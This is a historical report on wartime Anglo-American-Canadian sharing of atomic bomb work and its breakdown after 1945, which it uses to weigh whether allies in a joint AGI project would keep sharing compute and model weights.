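# Allied sharing of nuclear weapons work, its breakdown after 1945, and what it suggests about an allied lead in AI

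## The partners, the bomb project and the question about AI

During the Second World War the United States, Britain and Canada developed the atomic bomb together. Britain began design work in 1941 under the cover name Tube Alloys. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, started in 1942 and soon became much larger. In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill merged the two programmes in the secret Quebec Agreement, which also gave Canada a seat on the committee that oversaw the work. The partnership broke down soon after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing atomic information with any other country, including allies. Britain then built a bomb alone, and full exchange of weapons information resumed only in 1958.

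A comparable arrangement is now under discussion for artificial intelligence. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out one of the more detailed plans. Under it, the United States and eight allies would jointly pay for and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The bomb project is an obvious comparison because several countries contributed to it and only one of them had the bomb when the war ended.

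| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimate how little uranium-235 a bomb would need |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible |
| 19 August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement |
| 19 September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill record their post-war intentions in the Hyde Park aide-mémoire |
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
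| 1 August 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| 7 January 1948 | The three partners replace the Quebec Agreement with a *modus vivendi* |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 3 October 1952 | Britain tests its first atomic bomb |
| 3 July 1958 | The United States and Britain sign the Mutual Defence Agreement |

### What a bomb required, and who had it

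A fission bomb runs on a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split other nuclei. An explosion requires a minimum amount of the right material in one place, called the critical mass. Only two materials were practical in the 1940s. One is uranium-235, a form of uranium that makes up about 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two forms are almost identical chemically, so separating them takes physical methods that exploit a weight difference of about one per cent. Uranium with a raised share of uranium-235 is called enriched uranium. The other bomb material is plutonium, which barely occurs in nature. A nuclear reactor makes it from uranium-238, and chemists then extract it from the used fuel.

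Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated in 1940 that a sphere of pure uranium-235 weighing between 1 and 10 kilograms would be enough for a bomb. Most of their colleagues had assumed it would take tons. The figure was too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry a bomb and that the hard part would be making the uranium-235.

Building a bomb took ore, industrial plant and expert knowledge, and a shortage of any one could stop a country that had plenty of the others. Both routes to a bomb required large amounts of uranium, which few mines then produced. Canada had one, at Great Bear Lake in the far north. A Belgian company controlled the richest known deposit, in the Belgian Congo, so none of the three partners could count on that uranium without making a deal.

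The main expense was building the plants. Before the merger, British planners estimated what it would take to continue alone. A factory to enrich one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium a day by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion) would cost up to £50 million to build in wartime Britain. A reactor producing a kilogram of plutonium a day would have to be built in Canada, at a cost of £5 million, and would take up to five years. Plants to make heavy water, which slows the neutrons in that type of reactor, would cost another £5–10 million. The planners expected to need 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and 500,000 kilowatts of electricity. Britain was then spending about £430,000 a year on research and development for the bomb. The Manhattan Project was spending £8.75 million, about twenty times as much, and had awarded construction contracts worth £100 million.

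Knowledge was a different kind of bottleneck. Building a bomb required knowing how neutrons behave in uranium, how to make a diffusion barrier that does not clog or corrode, and how to bring the pieces of the bomb together fast enough. Even with enough money, such knowledge takes time to acquire. It is also awkward to bargain with, because a physicist who has explained a calculation cannot take it back, whereas a mine owner can hold back the next shipment and a factory stays where it is.

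In 1943 these assets were divided among the three countries. The United States had the plant, the labour and the money; Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, put the American share of the work at ninety per cent. Britain had scientists and a head start in theoretical work. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, was British, and Peierls and Frisch were working for the British project. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge of the American effort, concluded by March 1943 that Chadwick and a few others could help enough to justify the risk of showing them weapon secrets. British industry also supplied the powdered nickel that the American diffusion plant needed. Canada had the mine and the room for a reactor. The preamble to the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) calls for pooling "all available British and American brains and resources" and notes that a far greater expense had fallen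 on the United States.

Britain could therefore use its strongest asset, its scientific knowledge, only once, and that knowledge lost value as American physicists learned the same things for themselves. America's plants were on its own soil and became more valuable every month.

### Treaties, executive agreements and statutes

A promise by the United States to a foreign government can take several forms, and the form determines who can undo it. Mulligan (2023) explains the differences in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress. A treaty, in American usage, is an agreement that the executive branch negotiates, two-thirds of the Senate approves and the president ratifies. An executive agreement is equally binding under international law, but the president makes it without the Senate's consent. A statute is an ordinary law that both houses of Congress pass and that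 normally takes effect when the president signs it. A statute can prevent the United States from keeping an agreement with a foreign government even if it doesn't mention foreign governments.

Executive agreements are common. Treaties have made up less than 7 per cent of American international agreements since the era of the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Some executive agreements rest on a statute in which Congress authorises the deal, and some on an earlier treaty. A sole executive agreement rests only on the president's own constitutional powers. The Quebec Agreement was of this last kind, the weakest of the three, and Roosevelt kept it secret.

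When a statute conflicts with a treaty, or with an executive agreement that rests on a treaty or an act of Congress, American courts apply a last-in-time rule, under which the more recent prevails. But Mulligan reports that courts have ranked sole executive agreements below conflicting federal law on matters that the Constitution expressly gives to Congress. Courts may still uphold a sole executive agreement if it concerns a power that belongs to the president alone, such as recognising a foreign government, or if Congress has long tolerated agreements of that kind.

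A lawyer in 1943 would have given such an agreement some legal weight. The Supreme Court had twice, in 1937 and 1942, given effect to the Litvinov Assignment of 1933, an executive agreement under which the Soviet Union transferred certain claims to the United States. But both cases involved a conflict with the law of a single American state. An executive agreement that conflicted with an act of Congress was much less secure, although the doctrine was less settled in 1946 than it looks now. The earlier of the two rulings that Mulligan cites for the lower rank of sole executive agreements dates from 1953. Even so, the risk plainly came from Congress, because the bomb project depended on it for money, laboratories and factories.

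A treaty would not necessarily have saved the exchange. Under the last-in-time rule, American courts also let a later statute override a treaty. The foreign partner can still complain of a breach of international law, but American courts will not enforce the complaint. However, senators would have had to read a treaty to approve it. A Congress that knew of a promise to Britain might have written the 1946 law differently, or might at least have had to break the promise knowingly.

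Britain and the United States classified the Quebec Agreement differently. In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, and the UK Parliament's list, under *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, records the agreement as a bilateral treaty in force from the day of signature. A British official could therefore correctly call it a treaty, even though an American lawyer could correctly deny this under American usage. A U.S. State Department file describes the Quebec Agreement as the basic document of the atomic relationship and lists beside it the Hyde Park aide-mémoire of September 1944. The aide-mémoire's legal standing is even more doubtful because it was a written note of a conversation between two men.

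### Compute, weights, the frontier and a decisive lead

AI development depends on compute, short for computational resources. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as the chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. Developers need compute first to train a model and then to run it. Training repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough compute to run the model can use it without the developer's permission.

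An ally can have a share in an AI model in different ways. It may send requests over a network to a model running in another country's data centre, and the host can cut it off at any moment. It may hold a copy of the weights, which nobody can easily recall. Or its engineers may know how to train the next model, which is of little use unless they also have the compute. An agreement that promises "access" without defining it could mean any of these.

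A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparative study of national AI rules, treats frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Bengio and colleagues likewise use the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI. The relative definition matters for any promise to share, because weights handed over this year may be well behind the frontier next year. A member can stop sharing by withholding its next model, without taking back anything it has already handed over.

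The last term, "decisive lead", is the most contested. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes that definition and also gives a plainer version, in which whoever controls the AI could use it to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. This report uses "decisive lead" in the same sense. The argument that AI could produce such a lead is that AI able to do most human labour would speed up research and the economy, the gains might feed back into better AI, and a large enough economic and technological superiority would turn into a military one.

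Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive lead. This matters to allies because, if the leader cannot dominate other countries, those left behind may eventually catch up, though exclusion would delay them and add to their expenses. If the leader can dominate them, exclusion may be permanent. By this standard, the United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 but not a decisive lead. The monopoly ended with the Soviet test of 1949, and Britain, though shut out of the American work, had its own bomb in 1952.

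### The question

If allies pool their compute and one member ends up with a decisive lead, will that member keep sharing? It may not, because members contribute chips, money and engineers at the start, while the project still needs them, but the main benefit comes at the end, when the member that holds the data centres and the weights may no longer need the others.

Forethought's plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes and half of the data centres, and identifies a specific risk that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. To guard against this, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technique proves feasible, the weights would also be encrypted and split among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. Britain had no equivalent of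 either safeguard in 1943. Whether such safeguards would hold depends on much the same things as the fate of the wartime pool did: who has the legal power to end the arrangement, what the others can withhold in response, and how soon they could manage alone.

The nuclear case can show how sharing fails between friendly governments that have put a promise in writing, including the steps involved and who took them. It cannot give the probability of such a failure. It is one case, and people study it partly because the exchange broke down, so it is a poor sample of alliances in general. Sharing was also restored in 1958, which makes even this one case mixed evidence. Estimating how often allies in this position stop sharing would require a number of comparable projects with comparable stakes, and these do not exist.

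## The Quebec Agreement and how the pool worked, 1941–1945

### Britain's early lead

In the summer of 1941 British scientists were well ahead of their American colleagues on the atomic bomb. The MAUD Committee had divided the research among several universities. Peierls's group at Birmingham calculated critical masses, Francis Simon's at Oxford worked on gaseous diffusion, Chadwick's at Liverpool tried other ways of separating uranium, and physicists at Cambridge studied whether plutonium could be used in a bomb. Britain also had most of the world's heavy water, which a team of refugee scientists from France under Hans von Halban was using to study reactors.

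The committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in as little as two years. It estimated that a plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost about £5 million, which was far too low. By the end of 1942, American planners expected a diffusion plant of the same capacity to cost $150 million, or £37.5 million at the wartime exchange rate. The committee recognized that the work might be beyond Britain's means, and concluded that Britain could build pilot plants but that the full-scale plants would have to be in the United States.

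The Americans had no comparable plan. John Cockcroft, a physicist who briefed them on British work in 1940, found their project smaller and slower than Britain's. An American review in May 1941 recommended research on atomic power for after the war and said little about how to make a bomb. British reports went to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American Uranium Committee, who locked them in a safe. Mark Oliphant, the physicist who had given Frisch and Peierls their problem, discovered this when he flew over in August 1941 and went from laboratory to laboratory urging the Americans to build a bomb. He told the Uranium Committee that it would cost $25 million and that Britain had neither the money nor the manpower. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, received the final MAUD report on 3 October. Six days later he met Roosevelt, who agreed to expand and speed up the American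 project. Margaret Gowing, who published the official British history of the wartime work in 1964, thought that without the MAUD Committee the war might well have ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb.

On 11 October Roosevelt wrote to Churchill to suggest an exchange of views, so that any larger efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". The head of the American scientific mission in London delivered the letter by hand. British officials had already left a similar offer from Bush and Conant unanswered in August. When the Americans raised the matter again in November, Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, put them off, citing doubts about American security. (Soviet spies had in fact penetrated the British project, and one of them, John Cairncross, gave Moscow a copy of the MAUD report.) The British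 also worried privately that the United States might withdraw from European affairs, as it had after the First World War, and that Britain might then have to face the Soviet Union alone. Churchill answered Roosevelt in December with a general assurance that he was willing to collaborate.

Britain was probably never again in such a good position to bargain over terms as in 1941, when it had the better science and the Americans were the ones asking. The Americans might not have kept to an agreement made then, but British officials could at least have negotiated before the American project outgrew theirs.

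That took less than a year. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American project had money on a scale nobody had imagined, and British scientists who visited in 1942 were astonished at its progress. On 30 July 1942 Anderson warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that "unless we capitalise it quickly, we shall be outstripped". He wrote that Britain could still make a real contribution to a merger but would soon have little or nothing to offer.

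Churchill believed he had already reached an understanding with Roosevelt in June 1942 at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), they agreed to share information without restriction but put nothing in writing, so the Americans running the project could be ignorant of the policy, or pretend to be. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, in the U.S. State Department's official documentary series, reports no official record of what the two men said, so the main witness to the promise was Churchill, who stood to benefit from it.

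### The cut-off of 1942–1943

Until late 1942 the two countries exchanged mainly research results, because they had little else to share. The American project then moved from research to building factories. The US Army took over the project and put General Leslie Groves in charge of it in September. In October Bush and Conant persuaded Roosevelt that the United States should develop the bomb independently, but the Americans still had to decide how much to tell the British.

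Conant set out his answer in a letter to Bush of 14 December, which the historian Alex Wellerstein published and discussed in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). Conant thought allies should share military secrets only to help win the war they were both fighting. Britain had told the Americans that it would build no production plants during the war, so American knowledge of production could not help the British war effort, and Conant saw no reason to pass it on. His rule gave no weight to Britain's wish for its own bomb after the war, and it gave no reason to keep sharing once the fighting stopped.

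The next day the Military Policy Committee, a group of five under Bush that supervised the project, took over Conant's reasoning and much of his wording in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), a document now held by the National Security Archive in Washington. The committee worked through what Britain and Canada could do in return if the United States stopped all exchange:

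- Britain could keep back its results on gaseous diffusion. These would have been helpful, but the Americans had already decided to go ahead with their own plant without waiting for them.
- Britain could withdraw Halban's team, then moving to Canada. The committee rated Halban as perhaps the leading expert on heavy-water reactors, but thought the project could do without him.
- Canada could refuse to export heavy water from a plant at Trail, in British Columbia, although the United States had paid for it. Trail would yield half a ton a month from the summer of 1943. American plants were due to produce between two and five tons a month by January 1944, so a refusal would cause delay and no more.
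- Canada could hold back uranium ore. The committee was least sure about this, because nobody had yet established how much ore Colorado could supply. Elsewhere in the same report it stated that it had enough ore for the whole programme "in hand or on the way", but some of that was presumably still in Canada.

The committee judged that a complete break would not do the project unduly serious harm and would not be unfair. It argued that the basic ideas were common to both countries, that nobody could say which side had borrowed more on diffusion, and that the use of plutonium as an explosive was an American discovery. The committee left out the MAUD report, which Bush and Conant had read fourteen months earlier and which had helped them get funding for the American project.

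Even so, the committee preferred to restrict exchange to information that the recipient could use during the war, rather than end it completely. British and American engineers working on diffusion would go on talking freely. On plutonium and heavy water, the two sides would exchange scientific research but no plant designs. The Americans would share nothing on electromagnetic separation, which sorts the two forms of uranium with powerful magnets, because the British were not working on it. They would also share nothing from the secret bomb design laboratory they were about to build in New Mexico. Stimson similarly thought that, since the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work", it was better to go on for the present "without sharing anything more than we could help". American officials also suspected the British of commercial motives, because Wallace Akers, the director of Tube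 Alloys, and several of his colleagues came from Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British company that might want to sell atomic power after the war.

Roosevelt agreed to the restrictions before the end of December. The Americans then stopped sharing information on heavy water production, electromagnetic separation, the physical and chemical properties of plutonium, bomb design, and the behaviour of the fast neutrons that drive the explosion. The cutoff on plutonium appears to have gone further than the committee had proposed. The restrictions did the most damage at the Montreal Laboratory, where British and Canadian scientists, including Halban's team, were designing a reactor.

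Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists to the United States. That slowed some of the American work, and the Americans responded by cutting off the remaining exchange. Anderson's staff then estimated the plants, workers and steel that Britain would need to go on alone. They also allowed £3 million for research on diffusion and £1.5 million for a plant to make uranium metal. A British bomb would need priority over other war production and would still probably come too late for the war in Europe. They agreed unanimously that Britain should first try again to restore cooperation with the Americans.

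Each side had tested what the other could withhold, and the Americans had fared better, much as the committee had predicted, but the committee had not considered how long a president would let his officials quarrel with his closest ally.

### How the exchange was repaired

Churchill worked through Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. In a telegram of 16 February 1943, published by the Office of the Historian, he complained that the American War Department wanted reports of British experiments while "refusing altogether any information about theirs". Hopkins asked for details, and Churchill sent him a history of the affair. Churchill wrote again in March, and the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, inquired in April. According to entries in the Office of the Historian's *List of papers*, Hopkins twice promised an answer soon.

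Meanwhile, Bush and Conant had come to think that they needed some British help. They wanted Chadwick and Peierls to discuss bomb design with Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the new laboratory in New Mexico. Kellogg, the company building the diffusion plant, also wanted British comments on its plans. These requests supported admitting a few experts, but not resuming full exchange.

The two sides finally discussed their aims on 25 May, when Churchill was in Washington and Hopkins brought Bush and Cherwell together at the White House. Cherwell told them that Britain wanted the information so that it could have nuclear weapons after the war, not for commercial advantage. *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m* (Bush, 1943) is the American record of the discussion. Cherwell's answer addressed the American suspicion that Britain had commercial motives, but it confirmed the suspicion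 that Britain wanted a post-war bomb, a purpose that Conant's rule excluded.

Around the time of the meeting, Roosevelt assured Churchill that the project would be joint, and Hopkins confirmed this by telegram on 17 June. A week later Bush described Cherwell's position to Roosevelt, who apparently had not heard it before. Roosevelt did not tell Bush about his assurance to Churchill, so American policy did not change. After another telegram from Churchill, Roosevelt wrote to Bush on 20 July, instructing him to renew "the full exchange with the British Government". Bush was in London by then and did not see the letter for ten days.

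So when Bush and Stimson met Churchill at 10 Downing Street on 22 July, they did not know that the president had overruled them. Churchill pressed hard for cooperation. According to a history of the Manhattan Project by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he warned Bush that Germany or Russia might otherwise win the race for a weapon of "international blackmail". Stimson had just argued repeatedly with the British about invading France and did not want to seem to oppose them on everything. Churchill also said he had no interest in the commercial uses of atomic energy. Bush then proposed a five-point plan, which became the basis of the agreement. If Roosevelt's letter had reached Bush in time, he would have had much less room to attach conditions.

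Anderson drafted the text and Churchill reworded it. Anderson then took it to Washington on 5 August and negotiated the details with Bush and Conant. A year later Bush was still annoyed at how Roosevelt had handled the matter. In a 1944 memorandum to Conant, which the Atomic Archive reproduces as *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, he cited the episode as an earlier example of Roosevelt's habit of discussing atomic relations with the British without first consulting the advisers who knew the project.

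Historians give Britain different amounts of credit for the result. *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gives considerable weight to the president's personal promise. Hopkins told Roosevelt that he had made "a firm commitment to Churchill" and could only go through with it. (The two historians worked from classified files, but the commission's officials could alter what they wrote.) Barton Bernstein (1976) looked more closely at what the Americans had conceded. He found that nothing in the final draft contradicted their existing policy on exchange, and that Sir John Anderson's one important gain for Britain was the creation of a joint committee. Gowing was more interested in what the British meant to do with the information, and noted that the idea of an independent deterrent was already "well entrenched" among them. The first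 two accounts are largely compatible, because Churchill could get Roosevelt to order that exchange resume, but Bush and Conant still decided what the order would mean in practice.

### What the agreement said

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, during a conference mostly about the invasion of France. The four-page document has a preamble about pooling resources and avoiding duplicate plants, followed by five articles.

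The two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other. Because they were close allies, neither gave up anything by making this promise.

Under the Quebec Agreement, neither Britain nor the United States would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. On paper this was Britain's biggest gain, because it gave London a veto over a weapon that the United States would build and pay for. It was also the only part that troubled Stimson, who had reason to expect that Congress would dislike it.

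Under the Quebec Agreement, neither Britain nor the United States would pass information about Tube Alloys to third parties unless both agreed. This promise later embarrassed Britain, which had already made commitments to the French scientists on Halban's team.

One article of the Quebec Agreement let the president set the terms on which Britain could share in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages, because the United States carried the "heavy burden of production". Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world", and the article gave Britain no way to appeal the president's judgment. The article covered only industrial and commercial matters. It did not take away Britain's right to build weapons or oblige the United States to help.

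The fifth article of the Quebec Agreement set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington. Stimson, Bush and Conant represented the United States; Field Marshal Sir John Dill and a minister, Colonel J. J. Llewellin, represented Britain; and C. D. Howe, the minister of munitions, represented Canada. The committee was to agree the programme of work in the United States and Britain, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and plant, and settle disputes over the meaning of the agreement. The agreement has no voting rule and provides no way to break a tie between the three American members and the three from Britain and Canada.

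The same article set three levels of exchange. Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers would tell each other everything. Exchange in research and development would be "full and effective", but only between people working "in the same sections of the field". Information on the design, construction and operation of large plants would be shared through whatever ad hoc arrangements seemed necessary or desirable to finish the project as early as possible, subject to the committee's approval.

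The wording on research and on plants explains Bernstein's conclusion. It kept Conant's rule of December 1942 in friendlier language. A country could claim information about a section of the field only if it had work under way there, and a country building no large plants would struggle to show that plant designs would bring the bomb sooner.

The agreement also has no end date and no procedure for withdrawal. The promises about using the bomb and disclosing its secrets read as permanent, but the rules of exchange do not, because the article introduces them as a means of "bringing the project to fruition". An American official could fairly argue in August 1945 that the bombing of Hiroshima showed the project had reached that point. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt had given Churchill a broader promise about the post-war period.

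Canada did not sign the agreement but had a seat on the committee that would interpret it. Churchill had written to the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, on 11 August to propose a Canadian member and had suggested Howe, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). The catalogue also records that he sent King a copy of the finished text on the day of the signing.

Churchill thought it the best deal available. He accepted the veto on commercial uses and the restrictions on plant information, and in return Britain rejoined the project and gained the experience it would need to build its own bomb. The Americans got the British scientists they wanted, control over the commercial future of atomic energy, and a promise that Britain would not give the secrets to anyone else. In exchange, they gave up the freedom to decide alone whether to use the bomb, in an agreement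 that Congress did not know about. The British government did not publish the text until 1954, when it appeared as a command paper. But Ursula Kuczynski, a Soviet agent in Britain, had reported details of the agreement to Moscow on 4 September 1943, sixteen days after the signing.

### The committee and General Groves

Akers was so confident of the outcome that he ordered Chadwick, Peierls, Oliphant and Simon to North America before the leaders had signed. They arrived on 19 August and found that nobody would talk to them. Manhattan Project officials did not learn the agreement's terms for another two weeks, and Bush then told Akers that the committee would first have to settle the rules for employing British scientists. The four went home. Negotiations over the rules lasted until 14 December, by which time some British scientists had already started work in the United States.

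The Combined Policy Committee first met on 8 September 1943. Stimson learned only that morning that he was its chairman. The committee met eight times in two years, too seldom to supervise a project spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the detailed business went to a technical subcommittee under an American general, Wilhelm Styer. Chadwick sat on it for Britain, Groves's scientific adviser Richard Tolman for the United States, and C. J. Mackenzie, head of Canada's National Research Council, for Canada. The subcommittee could act on its own whenever its members were unanimous. The Americans had objected to Akers because of his ties to industry, so Llewellin put Chadwick forward instead. Chadwick also became head of the British Mission, the scientists Britain sent to work on the Manhattan Project.

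Most of what the British learned thus depended on the relationship between Chadwick and Groves. Groves ran the project by compartmentalisation, giving people only the information they needed for their own jobs. He applied this to Americans too, and the British had done something similar with radar, but it suited him especially well with foreigners. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, commented on Wellerstein's post that the agreement's passage about ad hoc arrangements for large plants gave Groves just the language he needed to withhold information. By Norris's account, one of Groves's first moves after Quebec was to show the British a progress report he had written for Roosevelt. The scale of the American work staggered them, and it was plain that they would be junior partners.

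Chadwick gave up hope of a separate British project during the war and, with Churchill's backing, tried to meet every request for help from Groves. This got his scientists into places that might have been closed to them under a more combative representative. It also meant that many of the best people in British nuclear physics spent the rest of the war in American laboratories, so by 1945 Britain had a lot of experience but very few nuclear facilities.

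### Where the British worked and what Montreal was refused

What the Americans had proposed to share in December 1942 differs in some fields from what they went on to share after Quebec.

| Field | American proposal, December 1942 | Practice after the Quebec Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Free exchange between the engineers on each side | A British team under Akers assisted in New York |
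| Electromagnetic separation | No exchange | Oliphant's team joined the laboratory at Berkeley, California, where he acted as deputy director |
| Bomb design | No exchange | British scientists worked inside Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico |
| Plutonium production | Research results but no plant designs | Montreal received some research data, but nothing from the production reactors and nothing on plutonium chemistry |

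The Americans shared work in fields where British scientists could save them time, but not in the one where Britain and Canada were working towards a plant of their own. The British came closest to full membership of the project in bomb design, its most secret part, although Conant had wanted in 1942 to keep them out of it altogether. Chadwick led a mission that included Peierls, Frisch, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, the fluid dynamicist Geoffrey Taylor and William Penney, an expert on blast. Four of its members came to lead research groups at Los Alamos, including Peierls, whose group worked on the physics of implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it reaches criticality.

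Montreal's experience was quite different. In February 1944 Chadwick asked the Combined Policy Committee for the means to build a heavy-water reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. Britain and Canada would pay, but they needed American heavy water. Conant was unenthusiastic because the reactor was unlikely to affect the war. Groves agreed to supply the heavy water on conditions, which the committee formally approved on 19 September 1944. The Montreal scientists could have data from the research reactors near Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but nothing about the production reactors at Hanford, Washington, where the Americans were making plutonium for the bomb, and nothing about the chemistry of plutonium or how to separate it from used fuel.

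Such lines were hard to keep because the same people and problems were on both sides. Conant had complained in 1942 that the boundary between research and development was "nebulous". Wellerstein notes that the British were almost entirely shut out of Hanford, which Chadwick visited once, but learned a great deal about plutonium at Los Alamos.

Conant's fear about secrecy turned out to be justified. Klaus Fuchs, who had come over with the British and worked in Peierls's field, was passing what he knew to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein calls him the most significant of the wartime atomic spies. But Wellerstein also writes that the British, including Fuchs, made major contributions at Los Alamos, so Conant was wrong to think Britain had nothing more to offer.

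Writers disagree about how much Britain contributed overall. The scholarly article *Crucial? Helpful? Practically Nil?* stresses the Frisch–Peierls calculation because it made the bomb look possible and gave Britain a stronger voice in discussions with the Americans. RAND's review, *British-American collaboration on the A-Bomb in World War II*, holds that Britain supplied much more than is generally appreciated. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of contribution. Britain supplied a tiny share of the money and labour, but its effect on timing may have been large, because the American project started in earnest only after the MAUD report. By 1944, though, Britain could no longer bargain with that early start.

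### The joint purchase of uranium

The partners were most nearly equal in buying ore. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust under the Combined Policy Committee. The Trust bought uranium and thorium, another possible source of nuclear fuel, outside the partners' territory. It had three American trustees, two British and one Canadian, with Groves as chairman. The United States was to supply half the money and Britain and Canada the other half.

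Britain had influence over the uranium supply that the Americans could not easily replace. The best ore lay in the Belgian Congo, the Belgian government in exile was in London, and British investors owned a substantial share of the mining company. In September 1944, Anderson and the American ambassador, John Winant, jointly negotiated an agreement with the Belgians to reopen the flooded mine at Shinkolobwe and sell its uranium to Britain and the United States. Buying jointly also kept the two governments from bidding against each other.

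Britain had little use for uranium during the war because it had no plant to put it in, so the ore went to the American factories. British officials were thinking of their postwar needs, and their half of the contract gave them something to bargain with when the exchange of information ended.

### Consent to the use of the bomb

By the spring of 1945 American officials were describing the bomb as an American possession. On 23 April Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the United States would be much safer in future if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. Two days later Stimson briefed Harry Truman, who had become president that month when Roosevelt died. Stimson wrote in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that the United States had shared the development of the bomb but alone controlled the resources to build and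 use it. No other country could match it for some years, he wrote, though this position would not last indefinitely.

The agreement still required British consent before the Americans could drop the bomb on Japan. Britain gave it at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test of a bomb. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, who had taken Dill's seat after Dill's death, announced that the British government agreed, and the committee recorded this in its minutes.

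British officials had hoped to make more use of their veto. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023), a study of how London came to authorise the attacks, finds that high-ranking officials worried early on about the strategic consequences of using the bomb without warning or preparation. Especially in 1944, they wanted to discuss with Washington the linked questions of how to use the bomb in the war and who would control it afterwards. Churchill rebuffed them. The study attributes this to his strong desire to bind Britain and the United States together and his poor understanding of how much the bomb would change warfare.

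Britain's best use of the clause might have been to delay its consent and ask for a firmer promise about post-war exchange in return. Consent was the one thing the Americans still had to ask Britain for in 1945, when they no longer needed British science. It is doubtful that the delay would have won such a promise. A refusal would have set Britain against an ally that was trying to end a war in which British troops were also fighting, and Truman might have gone ahead anyway. The Americans kept their promise to ask, but Churchill consented without conditions, so nobody found out whether they would have accepted a refusal.

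## What the leaders promised for after the war, 1944–1946

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Roosevelt and Churchill met in Quebec again in September 1944, when the Allies were winning in Europe and both men had begun to plan for the peace. They initialled a short aide-mémoire about the bomb at Hyde Park on 19 September. Niels Bohr had urged both of them to tell other countries, including the Soviet Union, about the project before anyone used the weapon, in the hope of an agreement on international control. Most of the aide-mémoire concerns their decision to turn him down. They would keep the project secret, might use the bomb against Japan after careful thought, and wanted inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

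One sentence dealt with the partnership itself. Under it, the two governments would continue "full collaboration" on Tube Alloys, for both military and commercial purposes, after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". The quotation comes from *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper written in the early 1950s by Gordon Arneson, the department's adviser on atomic energy.

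This went well beyond the Quebec Agreement, whose rules of exchange were tied to finishing the bomb. The collaboration would now continue after the war, and neither government could end it alone. It would also cover commercial uses, on which Churchill had previously accepted whatever the president thought fair. But the two leaders did not define "full collaboration". A British official could take it to include the designs of production plants, while an American could reply that the wartime collaboration had mostly excluded those designs, so there was no such sharing to "continue".

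Only two of Roosevelt's advisers, Hopkins and Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, seem to have known about the aide-mémoire. Three days after initialling it, Roosevelt called Bush to the White House and talked in broad terms about atomic relations with Britain in front of Churchill's adviser, Cherwell, but apparently did not mention the aide-mémoire. In a memorandum that the Atomic Archive reproduces, Bush complained to Conant that he could hardly disagree with the president about American policy with Cherwell in the room. Stimson's assistant Harvey Bundy agreed with Bush that it was an extraordinary way to proceed.

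Roosevelt died in April 1945. When Field Marshal Wilson referred to the aide-mémoire at a Combined Policy Committee meeting in June, the Americans could not find their copy. The British sent Stimson a photocopy on 18 July, but Groves doubted that it was genuine. The American original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, Vice Admiral Wilson Brown, apparently because whoever filed it thought "Tube Alloys" had something to do with ships.

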